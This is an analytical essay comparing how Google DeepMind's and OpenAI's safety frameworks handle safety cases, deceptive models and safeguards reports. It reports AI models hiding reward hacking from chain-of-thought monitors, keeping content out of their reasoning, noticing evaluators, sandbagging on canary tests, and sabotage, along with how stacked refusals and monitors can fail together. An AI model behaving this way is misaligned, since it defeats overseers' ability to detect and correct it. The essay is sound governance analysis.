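The framework did not commit Google DeepMind to withholding a Level 2 model, though that would seem to follow from the go/no-go argument it outlined for deceptive models. The only relevant provision was a general one, that a response plan "may involve" a pause when available safeguards are not enough. The passage on safety cases was also tentative. It began "Looking forward, we expect" and described what "AI developers should" do, whereas the misuse procedure set out what would happen and who had to approve it.

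### What happened to the argument

In version 3.0 (September 2025), Google DeepMind kept both Instrumental Reasoning levels with almost the same definitions, but called the section "illustrative only" and removed the passage on safety cases and control evaluations. It also said it had set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for the two levels, and it didn't include misalignment among the areas where it had identified severe risks to assess. Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still listed misalignment as an "exploratory approach", after the four risk domains.

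The company also became less confident about monitoring. In February, it said in version 2.0 that it believed a monitor reading the model's reasoning "is an effective mitigation" at Level 1. In September, it called this "one possible mitigation", which it might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. The practical difference is smaller than the change in wording suggests, because another passage in version 2.0 said only that monitoring "may be applied".

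Version 3.0 kept some of the argument in the safety cases it required for machine learning research. Google DeepMind listed the likelihood of misalignment among the factors to consider in these safety cases. Its example of good evidence was a set of tests suggesting that neither outside attackers nor "the model in question" could get around the safeguards. The requirement was firmer than anything in the deceptive alignment section because reviewers had to approve the safety cases.

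But it applied only to models that had already accelerated AI research substantially or could automate it. A model might be good at evading oversight without meeting either condition. In version 1.0, such a model could have reached the autonomy CCL. Version 2.0 moved most of that risk to the deceptive alignment section. Version 3.0 then made that section illustrative, so for almost seven months the company had no binding rule aimed at that kind of model.

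Version 3.1 filled the gap in April 2026. Google DeepMind dropped Level 2 and turned Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, changing only a couple of words in the definition. When a model reaches this level, the company must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. Reviewers must find that risk acceptable before external deployment or high-risk internal deployment. The company promises to add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if the risk from internal use would otherwise be unacceptable.

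The classification is puzzling because a TCL is meant for harm that is not severe, yet the definition still describes a model that might be "significantly undermining human control", which Google DeepMind treated as a critical level in February 2025. The company says it now takes a tiered approach, in which misalignment risks may begin at the TCL and may become severe at the CCLs for machine learning research. This makes some sense, because a model that can hide its intentions but can't do much difficult work is less dangerous than one that can do both. However, the company does not explain why losing control of a model could be severe only if that model is also good at AI research.

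Version 3.1 also makes a less obvious change to the grounds for accepting the risk. The company may show that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or conclude that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second option drops version 2.0's assumption that the model is trying to undermine control. Suppose the company estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a model would try to do so, and a one in two chance that it would succeed if it tried. The combined risk is one in 2,000, which reviewers might accept. Under version 2.0's approach, they would have had to treat the risk as one in two.

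Both calculations are legitimate, and a company with good evidence about a model's propensities ought to use it. But an argument based on that evidence, which Clymer and colleagues would call a trustworthiness argument, depends on how the model behaves in tests, and a deceptive model has a reason to behave well in them.

### Can a monitor still rely on what models write?

The premise that a model has to write out its reasoning to do anything difficult had reasonable support in 2025. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a post about METR's work, Google DeepMind researchers had found that a model's chain of thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. Planning to undermine human control would presumably be hard enough to require written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that reading the chain of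 thought had already proved useful for detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

Researchers also expected this advantage to shrink. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the method promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods. The OpenAI paper lists several ways this could happen. Developers might reward shorter reasoning or accidentally put pressure on its content. Larger models might rely less on written reasoning, and new designs might do without it.

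Google later had an accident of this kind. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. According to the company's longer report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

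On these figures, anyone who watched only the model's reasoning would have misjudged how its hacking changed. If the number of hacks rose in line with the telltale features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught only the mentioned hacks would have reported about a tenth fewer, even though the model was hacking about a quarter more often.

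The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and was not for a production model, and cheating on a training task is very different from undermining human control. Still, the accident shows that the premise depends partly on how a developer has trained its model. A safety case based on monitoring would therefore need evidence about the training history as well as tests of the finished system. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

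The UK government's evidence is broader. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated". The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 describes two of the tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

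In the first, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it had managed only problems of about six minutes. This bears directly on whether a model must write in order to plan. It doesn't show that a model could plan to undermine human control without writing, since competition mathematics is a different kind of task and the times are estimates of difficulty. But the premise holds only if a dangerous plan requires more reasoning than a model can do silently, and by this measure what models can do silently has grown nearly sevenfold.

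In the second test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute limits the finding to models given explicit instructions, and it has no figures on how often models do something similar in ordinary use. A model with this ability may not use it to deceive, but a safety case that already assumes the model is trying to deceive depends only on whether the model has the ability.

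A developer can easily overlook a change like this. Cheng points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

The institute also found that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning during testing that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, 凤凰网科技 reports. This is a problem for the control evaluation because a model that knows its reasoning is being read may reason differently, so its test results may not carry over to normal use. The outlet adds that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

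OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. The paper calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

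According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring valuable, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, a researcher at the institute writing in a personal capacity, judged oversight to be "pretty decent" and thought that models which deliberately misbehave can usually be caught. This is somewhat reassuring for day-to-day use, but usually catching such models is weak support for a claim that a model could not undermine human control even if it tried.

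### Retreat or realism?

The changes since version 2.0 look like a retreat if one compares the arguments. Google DeepMind had proposed to show that a model would be safe even if it were hostile. It then removed that proposal, moved the same capability to a lower category of harm, and allowed itself to rely on the model's good character instead.

The changes look more like realism when the company's obligations are compared. In 2025 the company expected to develop safety cases, but its framework did not make deployment depend on them. The 2026 residual risk assessment is less rigorous, but the company has to carry it out, and reviewers can reject the result. Later findings by Google and the AI Security Institute (AISI) also support the softer wording on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A company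 that had promised a convincing safety case based on such techniques might have had to either break its promise or write a poor safety case.

The immaturity of the science is a weaker excuse for requiring no written argument at all. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic argued claim by claim about its own model. It claimed, among other things, that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals, and for both claims it considered whether deception could be distorting the evidence. Anthropic admitted that it lacked high confidence in its measurements of the model's capabilities. Readers could therefore see where the argument was weak, which is much of the reason for writing one. Google DeepMind has since moved in this direction. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on loss of control, with a section on "key assumptions",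 although its framework requires no safety case at the TCL.

The removal of Level 2 is the hardest change to explain as realism. In February 2025, Google DeepMind used Level 2 to name the point at which monitoring would no longer be enough, and admitted that it did not know what to do at that point. Models have since moved closer to it. Reviewers can still consider a failing monitor when they assess the remaining risk, but the framework no longer has a threshold for deciding when monitoring has failed.

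## What must an OpenAI Safeguards Report show?

OpenAI's framework calls for a Safeguards Report once a model reaches the High threshold, but has no rule about safety cases. The report should list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, match each to safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't say how unlikely such harm must be before it will release a model.

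### The 2023 beta: the same tests before and after

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a simpler method. Testers would rate each model twice, as low, medium, high or critical, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For the "pre-mitigation" rating, they would look for the worst the model could do, using tailored prompts and versions trained for the misuse in question. For the "post-mitigation" rating, they would run the same evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation ratings were medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if they were high or lower.

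The beta included a mock scorecard, with X in place of figures. In one entry, a model can buy extra server space if testers give it enough supporting software, but fails to do so after mitigation. This and similar results lower its autonomy rating from medium to low. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, from the same month, called the framework "clearly underspecified" because all the evaluations were only illustrative and OpenAI had not launched the real scorecard.

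In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* still presented the before-and-after scores as how the company verified that its safeguards reduced risk to acceptable levels. Two months later, OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the change log, it calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach".

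OpenAI did not explain the flaw, but it was probably that refusals can hide the capabilities that a capability evaluation is meant to measure. Suppose a model can answer 80 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen, and after refusal training it answers none. It now scores the same as a model with no knowledge of biology, but a user with a good jailbreak might still get most of the 80 answers. In the beta, OpenAI did promise to test the "worst known case" for safeguarded models too, which presumably meant trying known jailbreaks. Even then, a low score might only mean that the testers had not found a jailbreak that worked.

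Some safeguards also leave the model's answers unchanged. The beta listed restricting deployment to trusted parties as a potentially effective mitigation, but a model gives a vetted biologist the same answers it would give anyone else. Rerunning the evaluation therefore cannot show whether the vetting works, or whether banning accounts after a violation works.

In version 2, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A lower bound helps detect danger, since a high score shows that the model has the ability. But to show that a safeguarded model is safe, OpenAI needs an upper bound on what attackers could get from it, and a low score doesn't provide one.

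The old method did have a fixed limit for public release, which was a rating of medium. Version 2 drops the terms "low" and "medium" because, according to the change log, those levels "were not operationally involved" in OpenAI's preparedness work. That is an odd description of medium, since a model rated any higher could not be released.

### From one scorecard to two reports

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the Capabilities Report as the new name for the scorecard. In practice, the Capabilities Report replaces only the scorecard's "before" half, and the Safeguards Report replaces the "after" half.

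For the Capabilities Report, OpenAI runs automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, testers use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. SAG can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

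A score above an indicative threshold isn't decisive, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. If every score is below its threshold, SAG may recommend no further action. For these weaker models, the whole argument for safety is the inability argument in the Capabilities Report.

If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. The process has four steps:

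1. List the plausible ways the severe harm could come about in this deployment.
2. For each of them, choose safeguards that already exist or that the company should build.
3. For each safeguard, choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" that it should meet.
4. Write the Safeguards Report, which maps the paths to harm onto the safeguards, gives details of their efficacy, assesses the residual risk and notes any important limitations.

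In an invented example, one path to harm might be a novice asking the model why a step in growing a dangerous virus keeps failing. One safeguard would be to train the model to refuse. The company could measure how long expert red-teamers need to get a useful answer, and set a threshold of 100 hours. Another safeguard would be a monitor that flags such conversations, with a threshold of detecting 80% of them. A reader who sees these thresholds can object that 100 hours is too short or that 80% is too low.

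However, OpenAI doesn't explain how to choose a threshold. Under the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind would have started with a tolerable number of incidents and worked out how robust its safeguards needed to be. OpenAI's staff could do the same, but they could also pick a threshold they expect the safeguard to meet.

The people who review the report may not see the thresholds. OpenAI mentions them in its process for choosing safeguards, but its list of what the report "should include" has only "details about the efficacy of those safeguards". A team could report that its monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations without saying that it had aimed for 95%.

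OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, with few additions and little new stress-testing. This makes sense for identity checks, which work the same way for any model. It is riskier for refusals, since a new model may respond differently to the same jailbreak. The framework partly covers this problem because it applies again when a model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, but someone still has to judge whether the old report fits the new model.

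### Claims about malicious users

OpenAI offers three claims that a report could make about people who want to misuse a model:

| Claim | What it means | Example safeguards | Example tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users cannot get the harmful help out of the model | Refusal training; filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data | Red-teaming that records the resources each success takes; public rewards for finding jailbreaks |
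| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, monitors stop or catch the users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated detection, human review, account bans | The share of harmful use that monitors detect; the time it takes to fix a new jailbreak |
| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use the model in a way that risks the harm | Identity checks; limiting some capabilities to trusted users | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

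OpenAI says it can establish that its safeguards are sufficient by showing that one or more of these three claims sufficiently addresses every "plausible known" path to severe harm. If the model reliably refuses, a malicious user gets no help. If it sometimes helps, a monitor may catch the user in time. If OpenAI admits only trustworthy people, refusals and monitoring matter less.

The evidence for trust-based access is weaker than for the other two. Here OpenAI's framework lists gradual release both as a safeguard and as the only example of a test. The company would learn whether its users were trustworthy by giving them the model and watching what they did. This could work well for common kinds of abuse, but it is a poor way to learn about a rare attack that kills thousands of people, because the company might have no clear evidence until the attack happened.

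### Claims about a misaligned model

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI lists five claims about why such a model would not carry out a severe harm by itself:

| Claim | What it means | Example tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm without human direction | Evaluations of long, unsupervised tasks |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming | Red-teamers probe for harmful actions; staff look for failures in earlier deployments |
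| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and these rule out the paths to severe harm | Large-scale use or tests in realistic settings |
| System oversight | People and other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them | Red-teamers train a hostile agent, or play one, and see how often the monitors catch it |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access or permissions it would need | Attacks on the system's protections, including "canary" tests |

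In a canary test, the model faces a simpler, easier version of OpenAI's security controls. If it can't break out of that version, it presumably can't break out of the real controls. As with the AI Security Institute's cyber template, this conclusion is unreliable if the model fails on purpose, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound for the model's real ability.

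These five claims fit the argument types that Clymer and colleagues set out in 2024. Lack of autonomous capability is an inability argument. Value alignment and instruction alignment are trustworthiness arguments. System oversight and system architecture are control arguments.

Trustworthiness is the hardest of these to support, but OpenAI allows a report to rely on it alone, because "one or more" claims can be enough here too. One suggested test for value alignment is that earlier deployments show "no significant evidence" of unexpected failures. A model hiding its aims would pass this test. The suggested test for system oversight is much stronger, because red-teamers may train an "arbitrarily adversarial" agent and check that the monitors still catch it. Google DeepMind also assumed a hostile model in its abandoned 2025 proposal. OpenAI leaves the choice of approach to whoever writes the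 report.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which he thought much better than the beta's single sentence on alignment. But he found the suggested safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate".

OpenAI's guidelines for High models also make little use of these claims. They require safeguards against misalignment only for models with High cybersecurity capability, and only for large-scale internal deployment. For High capability in AI self-improvement, the guidelines list only security controls, such as limits on who can reach the model's weights. This gap is strange because a model that speeds up AI research would do much of its work inside the company. OpenAI partly fills the gap elsewhere. If a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of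 harmful actions without human direction, one "potential response" is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report.

### How it compares with a safety case

A text search of version 2 finds no instance of "safety case". OpenAI openly adopted the term only in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applied it to training runs. Version 2 does use the phrase "Safeguards case" once. If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can or tends to sabotage its own safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers, it may require the Safeguards case "to be robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". This requirement concerns an argument, because the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient must hold even for a model that works against them. OpenAI never defines "Safeguards case", so the phrase may just be a slip for "Safeguards Report".

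The beta used the word "case" in almost the opposite sense. In one of its example scenarios, OpenAI's preparedness team sends SAG a "case", with evidence, that a newly trained model has reached high risk. This is closer to the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues proposed the following year than to an argument for release.

A Safeguards Report shares much of its structure with Hawkins's safety case for an insulin pump, whatever OpenAI calls it. The list of paths to severe harm corresponds to the hazard log. The claims about robustness, monitoring and so on are the sub-claims, and the efficacy results are the evidence for them. The report also has a warrant, which is that if safeguards sufficiently address every plausible known path, they have sufficiently minimised the risk.

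But OpenAI wrote that warrant once, for all its models, and doesn't require the report's author to defend it. The word "known" is the warrant's weakness, because OpenAI's list of what the report must contain doesn't include any reason to believe that the company has found all the important paths. A careful author might discuss this under "notable limitations", but OpenAI doesn't require it.

OpenAI also doesn't ask for the reasoning that leads from the efficacy results to the residual risk, though the report should contain both. A Safeguards Report can include the kind of explanation that Buhl and colleagues want from developers, and I expect a good one would, but an author can fill in every heading without it.

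OpenAI seems to have worried that people would use its framework mechanically. It warns that its examples "should not be construed as a definitive checklist" of the safeguards it will apply, and it repeats the warning in an appendix. This fits the idea of a safety case, in which the safeguards have to suit the particular system. It also means that nobody outside the company can cite a missing safeguard as a breach of the framework.

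OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its adoption of the two reports "parallels" the updated Responsible Scaling Policy of its competitor Anthropic, which makes Claude. The comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a further requirement, evidently from Anthropic's policy, for an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case must identify the most immediate and relevant risks and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no equivalent requirement, but for misalignment it provides a list of possible claims to choose from.

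### When two safeguards fail together

The missing step from efficacy to residual risk can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 harmful attempts to get help from a model. Refusals stop 95% of them, so 50 get through. Monitoring stops 80% of those 50, which leaves 10:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

On these figures, 99% of attempts fail, although neither safeguard would stop that many by itself. This is the appeal of what OpenAI calls "defense in depth". OpenAI connected the principle with Safeguards Reports in 2025, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* still used the term as a heading in November 2026.

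The calculation works only if the monitor catches 80% of the attempts that got past the refusals. Testers may well have measured its success rate on harmful requests in general instead. Suppose they ran it on all 1,000 attempts and it flagged 800. If the 50 that got past the refusals were a random sample of the 1,000, the monitor would miss about 10 of them. But these 50 succeeded because something about them fooled the model. Perhaps the user wrote in code or split the task into innocent-looking pieces. Either trick could also fool the monitor, so it could miss more than 10.

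In the worst case, all 50 are among the 200 attempts that the monitor misses, so all 50 succeed. That is five times as many as before, even though refusals still stop 95% of attempts and the monitor still flags 80%. In the best case, the monitor catches all 50 and no attempt succeeds. The two test results, taken separately, are compatible with any number of successful attempts from 0 to 50.

If OpenAI had set efficacy thresholds of 95% for refusals and 80% for monitoring, both safeguards would meet them in all of these cases. A report could therefore show that each safeguard had passed and still be wrong about the total by a factor of five.

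A developer can deal with this by having one red team attack all the layers at once and counting how many attempts get through them all. The framework doesn't prevent OpenAI from doing so, but its examples lean towards separate tests, such as red-teaming "of each oversight and review mechanism". It also suggests measuring robustness by the number of jailbreaks that monitoring and reports have found in past deployments. That count can easily miss the attempts that matter most here, the ones that get past both the model and the monitor.

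A second layer can still be useful. Even if the monitor stops none of the 50, the company is no worse off than with refusals alone.

### How much risk is too much?

Deciding whether to release the model requires more than a correct count of successful attempts. If each success independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm, ten successes give about a 1% chance of at least one such event, and 50 give about 5%. Both are far above the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues used as an example.

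OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gives no number for this and no description that would separate 1% from 5%. Two members of SAG could agree on every figure in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether it supported a release, and the framework would give them no way to settle it. Stein-Perlman similarly complained that the safeguards sections mostly give no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

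A limit doesn't have to be a probability. The beta's "medium" was a description in words, and a model could clearly fail to meet it. Leaving the number out is reasonable, because the one in 1,000 in this example is made up and a real estimate might not be much better, so a numerical limit could make a guess look more precise than it is.

In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and comes closer to a safety case than version 2 does. OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Toulmin called such conditions rebuttals. In the example above, one would be the discovery of a jailbreak that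 also evades the monitor. The framework refers to "acceptable levels" of risk and "appropriate safety margins", again without numbers.

The legal document did not replace the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out the case for releasing the company's first model with Critical capability. But OpenAI still wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying how much risk that left.

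## What has Google published when its models neared the thresholds?

Google says that no model from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Several reached an alert threshold, which Google sets below a CCL so that it can respond before its next assessment. Google says it wrote a safety case for one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it has kept it internal. For the others, it has published test scores, short descriptions of safeguards, and its conclusion on each threshold.

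### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and limitations. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made at a meeting with the Biden administration in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. PauseAI, a campaign group, alleges in its background paper *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release violated the commitments Google signed at the Seoul summit.

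Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company said that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. It also said a report on dangerous-capability tests was "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it removed the promise of separate dangerous-capability reports from the opening note and wrote instead that it might add new evaluations to its model cards.

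Google's position matched the framework then in force, which required an approved safety case only before general availability. But people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product, and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks before Google published its model card. The delay looks worse in hindsight because Google later reported that the model was its first to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks.

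### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the unpublished safety case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that it could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). At the time, a model reached this CCL if it could give an attacker with few resources a substantially better chance of causing a mass casualty event.

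The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that the model was substantially more helpful than web search for some parts of an attack. Google published that conclusion without the estimates. It also withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. That reason makes sense for details of weapons, but it doesn't obviously apply to a figure for how much the risk had risen.

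The company then described its safeguards:

- Training and filters stop the model from giving dangerous answers, and rate limits slow down anyone trying to extract them.
- An automated system reviews usage after the fact and passes suspicious conversations to human reviewers, including weapons experts.
- Google can disable the accounts of people it catches.
- Red teams keep attacking the safeguards, including with jailbreaks.

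Google developed "an internal safety case" from these safeguards and the red-teaming results. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, which also made the release decisions, reviewed the case before launch. To its credit, Google therefore seems to have followed the procedure in version 2.0 of its framework, and it started before it had established that the model was at the CCL.

Outsiders can reconstruct a little of the argument. Google reasoned that building a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the safeguards many chances to detect misuse. A reader could object that an attacker might spread the questions over several accounts or need help with only one difficult step. But the card summarises the safeguards without summarising the case that they are good enough. It has no figures for how often the safeguards refused harmful requests, how long the red team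 needed to defeat them, or what share of misuse the monitoring caught, and it doesn't estimate the remaining risk.

Google also launched the model with only interim results from outside testers. Three months later, it wrote in one sentence that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the CCL after all. The only safety case Google has mentioned was for this model, which it ultimately judged not to need one.

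### Gemini 3 Pro and a new set of thresholds

In November 2025, Google published a 25-page framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, the most detailed account it had given of a model's dangers. In mid-2026, it was the only report on Google DeepMind's page of safety reports. The results are easiest to understand when compared with those for Deep Think.

| Area | Deep Think (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
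|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out at launch | Below the alert threshold |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 12 hard challenges solved; alert threshold reached | 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, and 0 of 13 in a newer set; alert threshold reached |
| AI research | Average of 0.96 on research tasks, where 1 matches a human-written solution; below the alert threshold | About twice the Gemini 2.5 scores on two tasks, similar on the others; below the alert threshold |
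| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | The same totals |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet a risk area | Below the alert threshold |

On weapons, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below a warning level that an earlier model had reached, even though it scored significantly higher on one set of biology questions. Its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories did not change significantly. Google explained that version 3.0 of its framework, which counts additional expected harm, is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The experts also thought Gemini 3 Pro offered attackers minimal help, mostly by saving time, whereas Deep Think had given substantial help at some stages. Google may well be right about both points. But it doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much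 of the change came from the model and how much from the new definition.

Google tested for manipulation in an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot and others read flashcards with arguments for or against a position. The researchers then measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google described both the threshold and its assessment as exploratory.

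The cyber results are the most worrying because Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard challenges. Differences in testing may explain part of the increase from 4 to 11 solved. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it allowed Deep Think 50 attempts at each hard challenge and Gemini 3 Pro 75, with better tools. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a task, its chance of at least one success is about 40% in 50 attempts and 53% in 75. That difference is too small to explain most of the increase, and giving a newer model more attempts is the cautious choice because real attackers can retry.

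### The cyber argument, written out

Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro's cyberattack risk was low enough for release depends on the following reasoning. The right-hand column shows which steps Google stated and which it left readers to infer.

| Link | Support in the report | Stated? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes serious attacks cheaper by automating four kinds of skill, from reconnaissance to staying hidden | A study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, with experts' cost estimates for each phase | Yes |
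| The challenges measure those skills | Google and an outside company designed them for this purpose | Yes |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | 75 attempts per challenge, programming tools, web search, automated checks for deliberate failure | Partly |
| The model solved 11 of 12 hard single tasks but none of 13 complete attacks | Test results, preliminary for the 13 | Yes |
| A model that cannot complete an attack alone cannot help a person enough to reach the CCL | Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results | No; the reader must supply it |
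| The model is far enough below the CCL to allow for errors | A "safety margin" of unstated size | Partly |
| A model below every CCL is acceptable to deploy | The framework's own rule | Yes, but without a defence |
| **Conclusion:** Gemini 3 Pro is acceptable to deploy | | Yes |

I would press hardest on the missing link. Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns help to human attackers, while the 13 new challenges test whether a model can complete a whole attack by itself. Google recognized this difference in the Deep Think card, where it warned that an older set of autonomous hacking tests could not rule out this CCL, because people might get significant help with phases the tests didn't cover. It added that automating even part of the key skills could make sophisticated attacks cheaper. For example, a criminal gang might be able to break into networks but have nobody who can write an exploit, a program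 that takes advantage of a software flaw. A model could write the exploit for them even if it would get lost halfway through a complete attack.

Google's experts could read the transcripts, and they may have seen the model fail so early in the 13 challenges that it would have been little use to anyone. But Google didn't report partial progress or what score on the new set would have indicated that the model had reached the CCL.

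The 13 failures are also weaker evidence of inability than they seem. If the challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete one in ten such attacks would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Google instead chose the challenges to cover seven patterns of attack, but a test this small could still miss some ability.

Some of the testing was careful. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 hard challenges through unintended shortcuts, and Google counted them as solved after its experts concluded that the model could probably have solved them properly. Google also tested the final version of the model on these challenges, but for weapons it ran the full tests on a similar earlier version and only limited checks on the final one.

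### What the outside testers found

Google commissioned tests from independent groups, which used their own methods. They examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google used what they found in its decisions on the CCLs:

- On chemical and biological weapons, testers found that the model might save trained users time but gave less trained users minimal and sometimes negative help.
- On radiological and nuclear weapons, testers rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades.
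- On cyberattacks, they found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but weaker on hard ones.
- On AI research, they found it better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way by itself.
- On manipulation, they sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful answers.

Google judged all of the testers' findings consistent with its own results or a useful complement to them, but it didn't name the testers or publish their reports. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts. Naming them would take Google very little effort, and an outsider can't give much weight to an anonymous endorsement that the company has summarised itself.

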